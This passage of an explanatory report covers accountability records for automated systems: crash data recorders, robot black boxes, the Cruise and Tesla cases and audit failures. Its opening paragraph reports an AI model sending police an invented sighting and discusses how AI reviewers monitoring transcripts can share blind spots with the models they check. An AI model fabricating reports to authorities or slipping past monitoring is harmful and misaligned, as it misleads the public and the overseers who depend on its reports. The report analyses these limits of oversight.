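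That result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a reviewer with an even chance of spotting each case would still find all four one time in 16. A model may also share the blind spots of the models it reviews. If Claude didn't recognize that sending the police an invented sighting was harmful, it might not flag the transcript afterwards either. Anthropic published its results on September 9, nearly three weeks before it reportedly found the Philadelphia tip. Either the tip's transcript wasn't among the 481 million, or the scan didn't flag it, or the reviewers didn't consider it comparable to a break-in. Random sampling wouldn't have solved the problem, because someone who reads 1 percent of transcripts has a 1 percent chance of reading any particular one.

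Storage is a much weaker objection, at least for decisions about documents. A welfare office that handles a million claims a year and keeps half a megabyte for each adds 500 gigabytes annually. At five cents per gigabyte per month, storing that for a year would cost $300. Storage is a harder problem for vehicles and robots, because their cameras and sensors produce far more data. For the welfare office, nearly all the expense is people's time, which is a reason to decide in advance which events should trigger an alert and who has to respond.

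### Privacy and surveillance of workers

The privacy objection is more serious because the log's most useful field is also its most intrusive. A payslip can reveal a person's employer, debts and union membership, and a million payslips in one place would attract thieves. The office can reduce this risk by keeping the scan in the claimant's case file and only its fingerprint in the log. When the law requires the office to delete the scan, the chain of fingerprints remains intact.

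A fingerprint alone doesn't protect short pieces of data. Anyone who has the fingerprint of a monthly income can calculate the fingerprint of every amount from €0 to €10,000 and see which one matches. The software should add a long random number to the income before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number together with the income. After deletion, nobody can use the log to prove what the income was.

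The log also records how the caseworker works. A manager could use the entry for her nine-second review to rank staff by speed, and a caseworker who knows this may confirm refusals faster. If the office warns staff about short reviews instead, she can leave the file open without reading it. In both cases the recorded time becomes worse evidence of whether anyone looked at the payslip. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers before making them subject to a high-risk system, but a caseworker operates the tool, so it's doubtful that the duty protects her. The office could replace her name with a code and let managers look up the name only when somebody disputes a decision. She would still lose some privacy, but the claimant could find out whether a person had reviewed the case.

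Bias audits put the two aims in direct conflict because they depend on data about traits such as ethnic origin. Under the July regulation, providers and deployers may use this data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do and they record why. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An auditor who arrives a year later may be unable to repeat the test because the data has been deleted, even if the record explaining why it was needed remains.

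## What do recorders in vehicles and robots capture?

A car's cameras produce far too much data to store it all, so most cars save only a few signals from the seconds around a crash, in an event data recorder. A separate recorder for cars that can drive themselves stores whether a person or the software was in control. After a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, one signal, the position of the accelerator pedal, changed the dispute over who was to blame.

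### The event data recorder

An event data recorder usually shares hardware with the module that controls the airbags. While the car is on, the recorder keeps the last few seconds of readings in temporary memory, overwriting the oldest as new ones arrive. If it detects a crash, it copies the readings to permanent memory. A crash may cut off the battery, so a capacitor supplies enough power to finish the copy, and a field in the record indicates whether the copy is complete.

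In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the rules. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), the trigger is an airbag firing or a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. That is a hard jolt:

(8 ÷ 3.6) m/s ÷ 0.15 s ≈ 14.8 m/s² ≈ 1.5 g

Emergency braking on a dry road rarely exceeds about 1 g, so a near miss normally leaves no record. Hitting a pedestrian may not leave one either, because the impact slows an 1,800 kg car by only about 2 km/h when it hits an 80 kg person at 50 km/h.

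The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) adds a trigger for pedestrian crashes. The recorder saves data when a device that protects people outside the car, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates, though the regulation doesn't require cars to have such a device. The recorder must have room for at least three events, and it locks the record of any crash in which an airbag fires so that later bumps can't overwrite it.

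| What the recorder saves | US rule | UN rule (2021 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, accelerator, brake on or off | Required | Required |
| Steering, anti-lock brakes, stability control | Optional | Required if the car has the sensor |
| Status of emergency braking, cruise control and automated steering | Not required | Required if the car has the system |
| Period before the crash | 5 seconds, rising to 20 | 5 seconds |
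| Readings per second before the crash | 2, rising to 10 | 2 |
| Change in speed during the crash | 100 readings per second for up to a quarter of a second | The same |
| Location, date and time | Not required | Excluded |
| Sound and video | Excluded | Excluded |

The recorder stores how many times the car had been switched on before the crash, rather than the date. An investigator compares that number with the count at download to work out whether the record belongs to the crash in question.

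The US rule lets carmakers record either the engine throttle or the accelerator pedal. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) acknowledges that the two don't always match in modern cars, where electronics connect the pedal to the engine. When software controls the speed, only the pedal reading shows what the driver did. A proposed UN amendment described by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, would make throttle and pedal separate fields.

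### From five seconds to twenty

At 70 mph, a car travels about 16 metres between two readings half a second apart, and a driver could tap the brake in between without the recorder registering it. A five-second recording is also too short for many crashes. In a study for NHTSA, Virginia Tech researchers found that existing recorders had missed the start of the driver's steering in 64 percent of intersection crashes, 80 percent of rear-end crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which the car left the road. Twenty seconds would capture what the driver did in 90 percent of the cases they studied. Without the intersection crashes, 12.3 seconds would have been enough.

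SAE International, an engineering association, objected that the study measured what drivers did rather than what caused the crashes, and that the cars studied lacked modern safety features. NHTSA replied that driver error often causes crashes. In 2024 the agency ordered the change to 20 seconds of data at ten readings per second for cars built from September 2027.

Carmakers asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) now requires the longer recording in 25 percent of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and in all of them from September 2031. NHTSA had estimated the upgrade at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, but it accepted that redesigning models in mid-production would be disproportionately expensive. It also feared that some companies would switch their recorders off, which would be legal because the US rule applies only to cars that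 have one. An estimated 99.5 percent of light vehicles from the 2021 model year do. The EU, by contrast, requires a recorder in every new car.

The longer recording still won't show whether a driver-assistance system was on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, told NHTSA that it needs more kinds of data to understand crashes involving such systems. NHTSA considered this outside the rule's scope and left it for possible later rulemaking.

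### The recorder for automated driving

A data storage system for automated driving records a list of events instead of continuous measurements. Each entry is a timestamped "flag" that helps distinguish human from machine control. The system is meant for cars at Levels 3 to 5 on SAE's scale of automation, whose software does the driving at least some of the time. At Level 2, the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains fully responsible.

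UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, already requires such a recorder. Its entries cover events such as switching the system on, a request for the driver to take over, and the driver's override by steering or braking. An invented log for one crash might contain four entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:42:10 | Driver switches the system on |
| 17:58:31 | System asks the driver to take over |
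| 17:58:38 | Driver takes over by steering |
| 17:58:40 | Event data recorder is triggered |

The driver had seven seconds of warning and then two seconds of control. An investigator can use the last entry to align this list with the data from the event data recorder, which has no clock. Neither recorder shows what was on the road, so the investigator can't tell from them whether seven seconds was enough.

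In June 2026 the UN adopted a broader regulation on automated driving, No 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It requires a recorder, and manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform in use, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal from March that would have also required images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Images would help determine whether the driver had time to react.

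NHTSA declined in May to adopt an existing technical standard for these recorders, because its rule concerned only the length of crash recordings. If the United States votes for a planned global regulation that includes the recorders, NHTSA will have to start a separate process to consider it. California's vehicle code already requires makers of self-driving cars to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

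### Cameras and other sensors

Recorders leave out camera data because there is so much of it. A car with eight one-megapixel cameras, each taking 30 pictures a second at one byte per pixel, would produce 240 megabytes a second, or more than 800 gigabytes an hour, before compression. By contrast, the three driving signals that the new US rule requires will amount to about 600 readings per crash.

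Manufacturers can keep selected clips and sensor logs in the car or on their own servers. An investigator could use these to check whether the software detected a pedestrian and when it decided to brake. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, suggested to NHTSA that recorders could usefully capture what objects the system detects and how it responds to them.

Under US law, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and NHTSA requires carmakers to make a download tool commercially available. These rules don't cover everything else a manufacturer collects, so an injured person may need the company's cooperation or a court order to see other data.

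### The crash in Katy

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through a junction in Katy where the road ends and drivers must turn right. It crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police the car's automated driving was on. He also said he had passed out while using it, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

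Tesla published its own account four days later. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, wrote that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and that the car had reached 73 mph. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also quotes the statement that the driver "had the accelerator pressed even after the crash".

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (July 15, 2026), states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, and then "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The driver had correctly said that he turned the system on, but he left out the override.

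Covering Katy News describes this as independent confirmation of Tesla's statement. That is fair for the car's path, which a security camera also filmed. The pedal reading is harder to confirm independently because it comes from the car's own electronics. The NTSB attributes it to "electronic data recovered from the vehicle" without naming a recorder. Tesla and the county sheriff's office are both parties to the investigation.

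Some of the data probably came from a fuller record than the law requires. A US event data recorder doesn't have to save whether driver assistance was on, and it has to record pedal use only up to the moment of the crash, yet Elluswamy described pedal data from after the crash. The dispute was about who was in control, which automated-driving recorders are designed to show, but they are meant for systems above Tesla's Level 2. The proposed UN amendment would partly fill this gap by adding the status of Level 2 systems to the ordinary event data recorder.

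### What the Katy data left open

A pedal reading shows that the pedal was down, but not why. The driver may have passed out with his foot on it, mistaken it for the brake, or pressed it deliberately. Investigators found searches on his phone for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough" and "Tesla FSD too timid". The searches suggest he was impatient with the system, but they don't establish what happened that evening. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter two weeks before the NTSB's report.

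The preliminary report also doesn't specify when he pressed the pedal. If the car accelerated from 30 to 73 mph at half a g, that took about four seconds, so a five-second recording would contain only one second, or about two readings, from before the override. A 20-second recording would show much more of what the software had been doing.

Fortune (2026) wrote that the finding suggested the software was not to blame. The Next Web went further and wrote that, according to the NTSB, the driver had caused the crash. The NTSB's report, however, says the cause is still under investigation. NHTSA has also opened its own inquiry.

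The victim's family sued both Tesla and the driver less than a week after the crash. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the suit alleges defective design and relies on the same argument as a case that Tesla lost in Florida in 2025. Full override by the driver doesn't settle that claim, because a court could still ask whether a car should let someone reach 70 mph on a residential street that is about to end, whether it gave a warning, and whether it should have noticed that its driver was unresponsive, if he was. Tesla could answer that drivers sometimes need to accelerate out of danger and that software shouldn't stop them. To decide, a court would need evidence about alternative designs and how other drivers use the system, which a recording of a single crash doesn't contain.

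### An ethical black box for robots

A robot can cause harm without a collision, for example by failing to call for help, and a recorder triggered by a jolt would miss this. In 2017 Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed fitting every robot with an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously save sensor readings and the robot's internal state. Its main purpose is to help investigators find out how and why an accident happened, so that someone can be held accountable.

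Winfield's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022) introduces a first specification for social robots, which interact with people. The draft covers only the data and its format. Its fields identify the robot and record timestamped sensor readings, motor commands and decisions by the control software. The decisions are the most important addition, because a car's event data recorder can show that the brakes came on but not which object the software was braking for.

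Winfield also favours a common format because designers could use the data to fix faults, a robot could use it to answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?", and manufacturers could build one recorder that suits many robots. The standard is free to use and open to comment, but nobody has to adopt it.

Winfield's team built versions of the recorder for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot used in teaching, and for MiRo, a pet-shaped robot. These trials show that recording is feasible on simple machines. They are much weaker evidence that it would work on a humanoid weighing as much as an adult, which has far more joints and may run a large neural network whose "decision" is hard to record in one field.

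The researchers also planned mock accident investigations, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. In one scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly woman on the floor of her home while her care robot wanders about, having failed to raise the alarm. The investigators would compare the black box data with the witnesses' accounts. The data might show that the robot never detected the fall, or that it did but couldn't connect to call for help. The first fault would point towards the robot's designers, and the second perhaps towards whoever installed it.

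### What the law asks of robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 to take effect in January 2027, comes closest to requiring a black box. It applies to machines in general, including industrial robots and humanoids that work in warehouses. The control system must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software for five years. If the machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and relies on software for its safety functions, it must also record data about safety-related decisions and keep it available for a year.

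These records are narrower than Winfield and Jirotka's. They exist to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the regulation, so an injured worker has no direct right to see them. They also cover only the safety system, not everything the robot does. If a service robot pours boiling water where there is no cup, its collision sensors may have worked correctly and recorded nothing useful. A manufacturer might also argue that a model that stops learning before sale isn't self-evolving.

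It is harder to tell whether the regulation covers home robots, because it excludes many household appliances that already fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is such an appliance, but a humanoid that cooks and lifts people may not be.

Technical standards mostly address how to prevent injuries. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for humanoids because a robot that balances on two legs may fall on someone when an emergency stop cuts its power. IEEE 7001, a voluntary 2021 standard from a working group that Winfield chaired, defines levels of transparency for different audiences, including accident investigators. A manufacturer can use it to decide what to record, and a customer can require one of its levels in a purchase contract.

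## Why are logs not enough for machines in the physical world?

Some cars already record far more than an ordinary event data recorder, and two American crashes show how little that can help. On April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Both cars saved camera data and detailed records of what their software detected. The Florida victims' lawyers did not get that data for years. Cruise had its data within hours but left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal government.

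### What the sensors registered

The San Francisco crash began when a human-driven Nissan hit the woman on a crossing and threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent worked out what the Cruise car did next in an appendix to a law firm's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

| Seconds from contact | What happened |
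|---|---|
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies the pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | It begins to steer and brake because something is in the way |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts as the woman resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers an immediate stop |
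| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Only the woman's raised leg was in view of the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The collision software relied on faulty tracking data and placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, whereas it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact with a person. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop.

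A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The log accurately recorded the software's classification, "side impact", but that classification was wrong. Exponent could correct it because the car had also saved video. If no camera had covered that angle, the record would have shown only a side impact followed by a routine pullover and some odd wheel slip, and more entries from the same software would not have revealed the mistake.

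### Gaps between readings

The Tesla in Key Largo was travelling at about 62 mph (roughly 28 metres a second), according to Insurance Journal (2026). At ten readings a second, it would travel about 2.8 metres between readings.

Gaps between readings are less of a problem for measuring speed than for detecting brief events. Even hard braking changes a car's speed by only about 2 mph in a tenth of a second, so an investigator can safely fill in the missing values. But by Exponent's timings, the Cruise car stood still for only about 0.05 seconds. A recorder taking ten readings a second would have an even chance of missing that stop, and one taking two a second, the current US minimum, would miss it nine times out of ten. The stop matters because it distinguishes a car that was still braking from one that had stopped and then drove on with a woman underneath it.

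Clock errors can be worse than gaps. In the Key Largo data, the car detected a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) ahead. Suppose an investigator wants to know what the driver's foot was doing at that moment, but the pedal readings come from another computer whose clock is half a second off. The readings would be misplaced by 14 metres, two-fifths of the distance to the pedestrian. Investigators can correct the error if both computers recorded the same jolt, but a near miss doesn't produce one.

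### Reasons and alternatives

Exponent could explain why the Cruise car pulled over because that choice followed written rules. But a deep learning model predicted where people and vehicles would go next, and one contributing factor Exponent lists is the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane. A log can store the model's inputs and predictions, but not the reason for a prediction, which is spread across a huge number of learned weights. An investigator with the same version of the model can change the inputs and see what alters the prediction, but that is a new experiment and needs the company's cooperation.

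Nor does a log contain what would have happened if the machine had acted differently. Take automatic braking in Key Largo. The car detected a parked vehicle about 170 feet ahead, before it detected the pedestrian. If the brakes could slow the car at 0.8 g, a reasonable figure for a dry road, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph is:

v² ÷ 2a = 27.7² ÷ (2 × 7.85) ≈ 49 metres, or 160 feet

Full braking at 170 feet would have stopped the car just in time. If the brakes had taken half a second to respond, the car would still have been going about 29 mph at impact. If braking had begun only at 116 feet, it would have been going about 33 mph even with no delay. These estimates depend on assumptions about the brakes. They also assume the car was designed to override the accelerator, which the driver was pressing.

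### Too late for the injured

Reading a crash log cannot undo an injury, whereas a welfare office that finds an error in its log can still pay the claimant what it owes her, with interest. In San Francisco, the first company-wide message that the car had dragged the woman went out at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. Faster staff would not have helped her, because the car began moving again less than two seconds after hitting her.

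Records can still protect people indirectly if companies take more care because they expect someone to read them. This only works if the records reach an outsider, but the company that makes a machine usually controls its data.

### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee, the driver in Key Largo, was reaching for his dropped phone when his car ran a stop sign. It hit an SUV parked off the road while Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to it. Angulo survived with severe injuries. He and Benavides Leon's family settled with McGee and sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot should have warned McGee and should not have been available on that road.

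Thadani and Siddiqui of the Washington Post report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash at 9:14 p.m. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did.

About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching the computer on was risky because it could start updating its software and overwrite its data.

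Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to see what was on it, but he strongly opposed this. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for his access, and that October, five and a half years after the crash, he searched a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

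Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but had not hidden anything. He told jurors that Tesla would never have wanted to hide data showing that an attentive driver had time to react. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy on its central database, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's statement in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it.

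The recovered data did not settle who was to blame. At trial, both sides used a video made from it. Tesla emphasized how long McGee had to brake, while the plaintiffs emphasized that the system had detected obstacles and planned a path straight through them. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

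An anonymous source familiar with Tesla's thinking told the reporters that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict. Nobody can verify that, but the plaintiffs had been preparing to go to trial without the snapshot. A hash chain could have proved that the snapshot was genuine only to someone who had a copy, so it would not have helped them. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not extract such data from a crash today.

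Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

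### What Cruise knew and what it reported

Cruise kept its data. Within minutes of the crash, its staff had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, including shots of a trail of blood, and they were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. The full 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not alert anyone until 6:28 a.m. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met government officials later that day.

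Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" in meetings with officials, and nobody mentioned the dragging unless asked. People learned different things depending on who they were and when Cruise contacted them.

| Audience | What Cruise provided | Did it reveal the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
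| Journalists | A clip ending just before the Cruise car hit the woman | No |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion, according to Cruise staff | Yes |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles, October 3 | Probably the full video, with connection problems and no explanation | Disputed |
| NHTSA, at a meeting on October 3 | A video that an employee paused at the impact and never resumed | No |
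| NHTSA, later that day | A copy of the full video | Yes |
| NHTSA, written reports after 1 and 10 days | An account of the crash | No |
| NHTSA, written report after 30 days | A corrected account | Yes |

Cruise's first two written reports omitted the dragging. The company had left the reports largely to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he drafted the first one. Before the second, he asked colleagues for any updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA that nothing had changed. Lawyers had approved the first report, but nobody reviewed the second. Cruise included the dragging in the third report after General Motors pressed for it.

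Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead. Ten months later, Cruise admitted in a deal with federal prosecutors that it had provided a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The two may not strictly conflict, since the law firm focused on the meetings and the criminal charge concerned the written report. Still, readers of the company-funded investigation would have had little reason to expect the admission.

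The investigators interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents, but they still could not conclusively determine which video the Department of Motor Vehicles saw. The incident database recorded who had opened it but not who had looked at the photos of the scene. The investigators also could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that night (Fortune, 2024). The car's movements were logged to a hundredth of a second, but the evidence about the people supervising it depended partly on interviews, and some of them had been laid off and did not talk to the investigators.

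California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and the company stopped operating nationwide. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty under a consent order with NHTSA. The order records that Cruise had found four other crash reports with missing details and amended them. The criminal case cost Cruise another $500,000. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* explains that prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its agreement with them within three years. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines, because it could not run its driverless service in California without permits.

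### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise had to file those reports under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes involving self-driving cars or Level 2 systems such as Autopilot if the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

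Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person, or if an airbag deploys. The same deadline applies to self-driving car crashes in which a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious self-driving car crashes monthly if, for example, the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

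Under the previous version, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update within ten. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* defends the change by saying that the one-day deadline required staff to be available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. It adds that most companies contact NHTSA directly after a noteworthy crash. Cruise did too, but didn't mention the dragging. A longer deadline may produce fuller reports, although Cruise's second report was also wrong, even with ten days to prepare it.

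Consumer Reports objects to a different change, under which companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash in which the car needed towing unless it also meets another criterion. Even before the change, NHTSA had less complete information about Level 2 systems than about fleets, because fleet operators learn of their own crashes quickly, while a carmaker may never hear of a customer's crash.

The order also lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written narrative. NHTSA can refuse such a request. Cruise left the dragging out of its narrative, and if a narrative is confidential, a witness or journalist cannot compare it with what they saw.

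### Learning from the fleet

The best argument for logging is that it can prevent the next injury. After a crash, a company can send the same correction to every car it runs, whereas other drivers usually don't learn from one person's crash. A month after the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. Logs of near misses, such as sudden swerves, are even more useful because near misses are more common than crashes and a company can look for patterns in them before anyone is hurt.

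This is a strong argument for keeping logs, but it has two limits. The first is that rare faults may produce no warning. Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles before the San Francisco crash, the first in which one injured a pedestrian. That record is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one such injury per 1.7 million miles or so. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 1.7 million miles in less than three weeks.

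A company can also detect a pattern and fail to correct it. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes how driverless taxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, kept passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 such incidents during the 2025 school year. Waymo said it had completed a software update by November 17, 2025, but most of the incidents that led to NHTSA's latest investigation happened after then. The agency opened that investigation, which covers 2,895 vehicles, on November 6, 2026.

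These cases were easier to detect than most near misses because the rule is clear, a school bus is large and brightly coloured, and the district kept its own count. NHTSA's crash-reporting order would not capture an illegal pass, because it defines a crash as a physical impact. With a subtler fault, outsiders would depend on the company to notice the pattern and judge honestly whether its correction had worked.

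### Controls that act before harm

The alternative is to give a machine fewer opportunities to injure someone, most simply by limiting where and how it can operate. At the Benavides trial, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have used geofencing, which compares the car's position with a map and disables a feature on unsuitable roads. A care robot could have a speed limit near people, or be unable to lift anyone without a second attendant present. Such limits work even if the software misjudges a situation, as long as they don't rely on the same judgment. But they make the product less useful, and a geofence depends on an accurate map.

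The plaintiffs' other two proposals were a camera to check that the driver was watching the road and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replies in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that none of the three proposals was standard in 2019, and that cars which brake for objects beside the road may stop for no reason and be hit from behind. The objection to braking is reasonable but has to be tested, since the number of false alarms depends on the sensors and the threshold. It is weaker against the camera, which can sound a warning without braking.

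Sensors that work independently of the main software can catch mistakes it can't recognise. The Cruise car's wheel sensors came close to this. They detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others, and the car stopped even though its software had still not identified the woman underneath. But the difference had to build up first, so the car stopped several seconds too late. A pressure sensor under the bumper, wired to keep the car stationary whenever something was beneath it, could have acted before the car moved off. It would sometimes stop a car because of a cardboard box, which seems acceptable at walking pace but would be dangerous on a motorway.

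Physical stops don't require the machine to understand anything. Factories put robots behind fences with gates that cut the power when opened, or use light beams that stop the robot when someone crosses them. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in the half-second that a robot arm might take to stop, so the beam has to be at least that far from the arm's reach. Where people and robots share a space, designers can limit the motors' force or make the arm light enough that a blow only bruises. A robot that balances on two legs or is carrying a patient needs a safe way to lower itself or the patient before the power goes off.

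Companies rely on human intervention more often than any other control, but it is probably the weakest one for fast machines. Exponent cites research finding that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead. At 62 mph, a car travels about 42 metres in that time, which is farther than the distance at which the Tesla detected the pedestrian. That response time also assumes the driver is looking, and McGee was not. Neither was the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver.

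Remote staff have more time if the car has already stopped, but may see less. In one of the Austin cases, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, received help from an operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The software could have kept the car stopped until the arms folded in, whatever the operator advised. A person is better at deciding whether a stopped machine may start again than at catching its mistakes at speed, but the machine should still have limits that this person cannot override with one click.

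American regulators plan to require one such control and may stop requiring another. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces more time for carmakers to fit a system that brakes when the driver doesn't. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. A pedal is of little use in a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat, but passengers would still need some way to stop the car.

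The administration is also working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). One planned rule, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, would lead to repeatable tests of what a self-driving system can do and where it may drive. Such a test could include a person lying in front of the bumper. For now, NHTSA plans only to ask the public how to assess these systems.

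## Why do audit findings often have no consequences?

Crash data was hard to get in the Tesla and Cruise cases, but even when investigators have all the data and publish exactly what went wrong, the people in charge may not have to answer for it. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found fault with the company, the safety operator in the car and the state, but only the operator was convicted of a crime.

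### Where findings stall

| What is missing | How the finding stalls |
|---|---|
| An agreed standard | The organisation accepts the figures but says they are good enough |
| A forum with power | The auditor publishes the result, and nobody can make the organisation reply |
| One responsible party | Several organisations each did part of the work and blame the others |
| Affected people who know | Nobody complains or sues, because nobody has heard of the finding |
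| A sanction | The organisation thanks the auditors and carries on |

Sometimes nobody is responsible for an error, even though everyone involved followed the rules. Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant because of a score from a screening company, which bought its data from a firm that copies court records. If the records firm confused two people with the same name, an auditor might still find that all three businesses had followed their own procedures. In *Data Patching*, Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found many failures of this kind in interviews with 41 people in Bangladesh whose valid documents had lost their value when they moved between institutions. Often both institutions had followed their own rules, and nobody was responsible for the step in between. The interviews don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers looked for people who had experienced it. The problem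 can also occur without AI.

The people a system has harmed usually have the strongest reason to act on an audit, but they may never see it. Ojewale and colleagues found no registry where the public could look up audit reports. Eticas audited a child welfare system, but the public still doesn't know which country's system it was, so the families it scored can't use the findings to challenge their scores.

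### Auditing as ritual

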